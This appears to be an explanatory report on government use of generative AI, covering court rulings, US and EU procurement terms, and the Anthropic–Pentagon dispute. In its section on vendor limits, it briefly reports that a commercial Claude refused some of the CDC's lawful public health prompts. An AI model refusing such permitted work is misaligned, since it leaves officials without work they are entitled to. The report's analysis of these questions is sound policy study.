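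The judge didn't formally rule on who must check AI-generated citations. He had little need to, because the CPS accepted that its own lawyer should have checked them, and the High Court had already held in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. The High Court gave that judgment on 6 June 2025, three days after the CPS filed its first document and six days before the barrister repeated the error.

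The duty in *Ayinde* binds private lawyers and prosecutors equally. But someone facing the state without a lawyer may well assume that its prosecutors cite real cases, whereas Tobosaru had lawyers who looked up every one. That is a good reason for public bodies to check citations more carefully than the professional minimum requires, although Sweeting didn't impose such a rule.

### Police reports, visas and asylum interviews

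Judges have also come across officials' use of AI in cases about other matters. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, gave her reasons for restricting immigration agents' use of force at protests. Body camera footage had shown an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief description and some images. In a footnote, she wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage. An appeals court suspended her order as too broad, and the footnote set no legal rule, but it shows the practical risk that a report loses much of its value as evidence if the officer who signed it didn't write down what he remembered.

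In Canada, the principle that a decision is the official's own has worked against claimants. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, the processing tool that researchers couldn't find on Canada's public register. The Federal Court said that a visa officer had made the decision, and that the court's job was to review whether it was reasonable, regardless of any role AI had played. Chinook isn't a language model, but the same reasoning would apply if an officer had used one.

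McMahon and the Canadian judge both treated the official as the decision-maker. From this, McMahon concluded that the government had to answer for ChatGPT's reasons, while the judge in *Haghshenas* concluded that the court had little cause to examine the software. The Canadian approach is sensible when the written reasons and the file show what went wrong. It is much less sensible when a tool has left something out, because the decision may look reasonable to a judge who reads only what the officer read.

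Asylum cases could test officials' use of generative AI in British courts. The Home Office, the interior ministry, has trialled a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the staff who decide claims. Its 2025 evaluation reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and these were removed from the trial. If a summary left out a man's account of his arrest and an official rejected his claim for lack of detail, he would first have to find out that a summary existed. He could then argue that the official ignored relevant evidence, which is a long-established ground of judicial review and requires no new law about AI.

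### What an official has to do now

After McMahon's ruling, a grants official in the United States who wants to use ChatGPT to choose which grants to end should make sure that the person with the legal power actually makes the decision. She should ask the model only about criteria that the law allows her to use. If she copies its reasons, she should expect to defend them as her own, including any that mention race or religion. If someone sues, she will have to hand over the prompts and answers along with the rest of the file. In England, an official's lawyers must check that every case they cite in court exists.

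The judges applied rules about legal powers, discrimination and honesty in court that they would also have applied to work done with a spreadsheet or by a careless assistant. Because these rules are general, the rulings are easier to extend to new tools, but they also leave open the questions specific to language models.

No judge in these cases had to decide how often a model may be wrong before relying on it becomes unlawful. None ruled that officials must tell people that AI helped write the reasons they receive, or said how closely an official must check those reasons before signing. Fox was an easy case because he apparently checked nothing. A harder case would be an official who asks a model a lawful question about 300 files, reads 60 of them in full, finds that the model was right about 58, and trusts it on the other 240.

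## Whether government use sets standards for industry

Suppose a private foundation that funds chess buys the same AI assistant as the grants office that refused the village sports club. The office has duties to the public that the foundation mostly doesn't have. But if the vendor finds it easier to treat both customers alike, the foundation could also get the safeguards that the office demands.

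Evidence that government use sets standards for industry would be a firm that changed what it does for other customers because of something a government required of itself or its suppliers. A law that binds firms directly doesn't count, because a bank that keeps logs to comply with the EU AI Act, for example, is obeying a legislature rather than copying a government agency. A version that a vendor sells only to the government doesn't count either, because other customers never get it.

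Government practice could reach the foundation through contract terms, through a purchasing standard that other buyers adopt, through court rulings, or simply by example.

### What US agencies ask of their vendors

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, came out on the same day as M-25-21, the memorandum on high-impact AI. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025. Agencies must include terms on these matters, among others:

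- The agency can test the system regularly, and the vendor must allow the access and time this takes.
- The vendor may not train commercial models on the agency's non-public data or the system's outputs without explicit consent.
- The agency can move its data and models to another vendor at a reasonable cost.
- For high-impact uses, the vendor complies with the safeguards in M-25-21.

An agency that runs its own independent tests must use data it has chosen itself, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. This is sensible, since a vendor that knew the questions could prepare the system for them. The foundation would benefit from the same right but would have to negotiate for it, and a small customer usually gets the vendor's standard contract.

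The memorandum is public, so the foundation could at least copy its list of demands, but the useful details are harder to get. OMB told the General Services Administration (GSA) to build an online collection of standard clauses and negotiated prices, but only executive agencies can use it. Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing a vendor's test results "internally", but vendors can still forbid agencies to share them outside the government.

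M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The exemption spares agencies a lot of pointless negotiation. But these are the products that agencies and private customers are most likely to have in common, so exempting them removes some of the easiest ways for a federal requirement to affect what private customers get.

### The rules on "unbiased" models

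In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December the Office of Management and Budget turned it into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum requires language models that agencies buy to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and developers don't intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

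*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article about OMB's earlier AI rules, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures. Here the procedure mostly consists of paperwork. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things and may ask for more if the planned use justifies it. The table also includes the documents in GSA's first draft of a standard AI clause, from March 2026, which GSA later replaced.

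| What the vendor provides | Where the request comes from | Can other buyers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | M-26-04, always | Usually, because large developers publish theirs |
| Model, system or data cards, which summarise training, risks and test scores | M-26-04, always | Usually, for the same reason |
| User guides and tutorials | M-26-04, always | Usually |
| A way to report bad outputs | M-26-04, always | Usually, in some form |
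| Standing instructions to the model, content filters, results of bias tests | M-26-04, if the agency asks | Only if the vendor agrees |
| Information for an impact assessment | M-25-22, for high-impact uses | Only if the vendor agrees |
| Decision logic, known biases and limitations | GSA's March draft, on request | Not from the government, if the vendor marks them confidential |

The main developers were already publishing the documents that every agency must request. System and model cards grew out of a format that researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019. In this case the government adopted an industry practice and made it a condition of sale.

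The more revealing documents mostly stay with the agency. GSA's draft barred the government from disclosing a vendor's confidential documents "absent specific legal requirements". A journalist could file a freedom of information request but might get little, because US law exempts confidential commercial information.

Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair, because the bias tests that an agency may ask to see are the vendor's own, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" or before using an option to extend them. However, an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach.

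A vendor can also comply cheaply by adding instructions or filters to the version it sells to agencies and leaving the underlying model alone. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, which gives vendors another reason not to redesign their products for every customer.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its standard terms can affect a large part of the market. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much more demanding than either memorandum. It would have required vendors to use only American AI systems, report security incidents within 72 hours, and make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new model for 30 days before losing access to the old one. That last term would help any customer, public or private, whose vendor replaces a model.

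Several terms in the draft would have kept improvements from reaching other customers. The government would have had exclusive use of anything the vendor customised for it, and would not have had to disclose its test questions or methods. Vendors could not have used feedback containing government data to improve their systems generally, and good bug reports often contain such data. If the grants office had sent its vendor an application that the assistant misread, the vendor could have fixed the problem for the office but could not have used that example to improve the foundation's version.

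GSA had reasons for these restrictions, since an application may contain private information and taxpayers had paid for the custom work. But a contract that protects government data this strictly is a poor way to spread what the government learns.

Industry objected to the draft. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had postponed the clause and extended the comment period. GSA published a revision on 17 June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revision applied only to contractors that process government data with a language model, but it set more detailed duties for them. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) mentions an exception for trade secrets and a chance for vendors to fix a breach before they lose the contract.

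*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections to GSA's revised AI clause in August, including to the treatment of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles. GSA issued its final language around 1 October as a "deviation", which lets it use a clause before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the start date and reports that the text includes changes industry groups had requested.

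Vendors changed the government's terms for this clause through consultation. Consultation is normal, and some of the objections were probably right. A ban on every foreign AI component, for instance, would have been very hard to follow. The final clause has been in force for less than two months, and there is no evidence yet that it has changed what vendors offer other customers.

### Clauses that began in Amsterdam

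Europe's best-known AI contract terms began in Amsterdam, which started developing standard clauses for buying algorithms in 2018. The city wanted to be able to explain to residents how a system worked and to check it without being blocked by a vendor's trade secrets. A group of European procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, used Amsterdam's clauses as the basis for model clauses for the whole EU. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI.

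Under the full version of the clauses, the supplier must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow audits and help the public body explain individual decisions. These terms would have helped the Dutch welfare office that couldn't say how often Avola made mistakes. But the clauses are voluntary, and a public body can choose to use only some of them.

The Amsterdam clauses spread mainly from one public buyer to others. Unlike GSA's collection, they are openly published, so the foundation could already attach them to its own contract. Few private buyers have probably done so, because the main obstacle is getting a vendor to sign. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give every deployer instructions and information about accuracy. Private buyers in Europe will then get some of what the clauses promise, but because of legislation rather than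 government purchasing.

Contract terms could therefore plausibly influence industry, but there is little evidence that they do. The most likely benefit would be hard to see. If an agency's test reveals a flaw in a shared model and the vendor fixes the model itself, the foundation gets a better tool without hearing about the test.

### Two purchasing standards that did spread

Accessibility is the best precedent. In 1998 the US Congress strengthened Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. A trade association worked with the General Services Administration on a template in which vendors state how far a product meets the standard, for example whether a blind person's screen reader can read its buttons. Vendors now routinely publish completed templates, and universities and companies ask for them before buying.

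Something similar happened in Europe, where officials originally commissioned a technical standard for accessibility in public purchasing. That standard is now a main reference for firms that must comply with the European Accessibility Act, which has applied to many private products and services since June 2025.

Government purchasing is only part of the reason accessibility has improved. Disabled customers have also sued companies under other laws, and an international consortium wrote the web accessibility guidelines on which both standards draw. Vendors fill in the templates themselves, and some overstate how accessible their products are.

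FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, began in 2011. An independent assessor checks a service against a common set of controls, and agencies can reuse the result. A nonprofit launched a version for state governments in 2021. The standard also reached private firms, through contracts rather than imitation. Defence contractors that store certain sensitive information in the cloud must use a service with equivalent security.

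Amazon and Microsoft obtained FedRAMP authorisation for some of their ordinary commercial services, so private customers of those services benefit from the same controls. Both companies also run separate government clouds, whose extra protections most customers don't get.

These cases suggest four conditions that help a purchasing standard to spread.

| Condition | Accessibility | FedRAMP | US terms for generative AI |
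|---|---|---|---|
| All customers get the same product | Usually | Partly | Partly: often the same model, with different settings and terms |
| Someone can check compliance objectively | Often | Yes, with accredited assessors | Difficult for truthfulness and neutrality |
| Other buyers can see the result | Usually | They can see which services passed, but not the full security file | They can see cards and policies, but little else |
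| Other buyers have a reason to ask | Yes, including disability law | Yes, for states and defence contractors | Sometimes, for example to avoid discrimination claims |

Generative AI does worst on objective checking. Two testers will usually agree on whether a screen reader announces a button, but they may well disagree on whether an answer about climate change is neutral. A narrower requirement, such as a published rate of omissions when a model summarises benefit files, would be easier to copy. The grants office and the foundation could both use that number, even if their politics differed.

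FedRAMP certifies the security of a service, not the quality of its output. Anthropic's Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP's highest level in 2025. That gives an agency good reason to trust how the service protects data, but it doesn't show whether Claude's summary of a veteran's file is complete.

### Companies and the humanities grants ruling

Law firms have told companies to learn from the May 2026 ruling on the humanities grants, in which a judge treated the reasons ChatGPT generated as the government's own. Two of its lessons apply well to companies. If a company asks a chatbot whom to dismiss and adopts an answer that mentions race, it would struggle to blame the chatbot under employment discrimination law. The company's prompts and the chatbot's answers could also become evidence if an employee sued.

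The legal grounds apply much less to private organisations. A private foundation needs no authority from Congress, and the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection bind only the state. If the foundation asked ChatGPT to remove every project that criticised the president, it would probably be within its rights. Race discrimination in contracts is also unlawful for private parties, but under a different law.

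Companies also had earlier reasons to be careful. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a software company was liable for discrimination as the agent of employers who used its screening tools. *Moffatt*, the case about Air Canada's chatbot, was also a customer's dispute with a company. If an employer tightens its rules on AI this year, the humanities ruling may be one of several reasons.

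Advice from law firms shows only what lawyers recommend, and lawyers benefit when clients worry. Better evidence would be companies that started keeping prompts, or stopped using chatbots in dismissals, and gave this ruling as the reason. Without such cases, the ruling is best regarded as a useful warning with an unknown effect.

### Whether firms copy registers and assessments

It is hard to find a firm that has followed governments in publishing a list of its AI uses. A bank that listed every model it uses on customers would help its competitors and anyone who wanted to sue it. Firms also have no obvious format to copy, since governments collect different information in their registers from one another.

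Impact assessments are a more promising case. Microsoft published its own template for AI impact assessments in 2022, three years after Canada's directive took effect, which is consistent with a firm copying a government. But environmental and privacy assessments are decades older than both, so Canada and Microsoft may each have drawn on those instead.

Many companies also follow the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. This shows that a government can influence firms without passing a law. However, NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that wanted to use it, so companies that follow it aren't copying a duty the government first imposed on itself. There is less evidence that governments influence industry by example than by the other three routes.

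### When the vendor sets the limits

Governments rely on a small number of model developers, so a vendor's rules can also constrain government agencies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic, its partners and the government then adjusted access to suit the agency's work. Nothing in the court's record suggests bad faith, but before that change, a company's safety rules, which no legislature had approved, limited what public health officials could do with the tool.

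The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had its own version of Claude, called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed work that the commercial terms did not, such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

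Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

### Both sides' case

The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military acts within the law, and that a supplier can't veto their decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum behind the designation, described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile party that might alter or disable it during an operation. He said Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

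At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders face real uncertainty if a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses.

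Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote the existing laws. It says it never objected to particular operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the court in May that a government that distrusts a product can stop buying it, a less drastic step that Congress requires agencies to consider first. Anthropic regards the designation as punishment for its public position.

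The dispute is partly about who should set limits when legislation doesn't. The government has a good argument that it is strange for an unelected company to set them, but Anthropic also has a good one, that a supplier need not sell a product for work it considers unsafe. Neither argument alone settles whether the government may do more than choose another vendor.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued under two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The court relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. It also noted that Michael had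 told Amodei by email on 4 March, a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The judge accepted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two judges found that Hegseth had not violated that Act or the Constitution, and a third dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for considering continued use of Claude a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

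The California court found the broader measures unlawful, but the department can still keep Claude out of its supply chain because the rulings concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. Morse based this prediction on the court's having reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

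### Whether the Pentagon's terms reached anyone else

The demand for fewer limits spread within the government. In January, Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" term for all the department's AI contracts. GSA's draft clause appeared a week after the break with Anthropic and covered civilian agencies too. It would have licensed AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

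"Lawful" use is a weaker limit on a public body than it may seem, because it doesn't cover uses that legislators haven't yet considered, and a government can often change its own policies quickly. But the vendor's limits were weak too. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it might never have learned of a breach. The people such surveillance would affect couldn't have enforced the contract either.

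Private customers probably noticed little change in their terms. GSA's draft explicitly didn't require vendors to retrain their models, and Claude Gov shows that a company can offer the military looser conditions than it offers everyone else. When a government has a separate version, other customers keep the same safeguards whether that government wants more or fewer.

Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic could have had a much wider effect. Read literally, it would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with one military contract from using Claude in its payroll office. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. The court ruled that the ban exceeded Hegseth's authority.

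Anthropic had by then presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more in cancelled contracts, while its agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. If the government can frighten away a vendor's other customers, it can therefore have much more influence over the vendor than its own spending suggests. The California court also found that the government's actions had chilled speech. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might decide not to publicly defend a safety limit that could also have protected its private customers.
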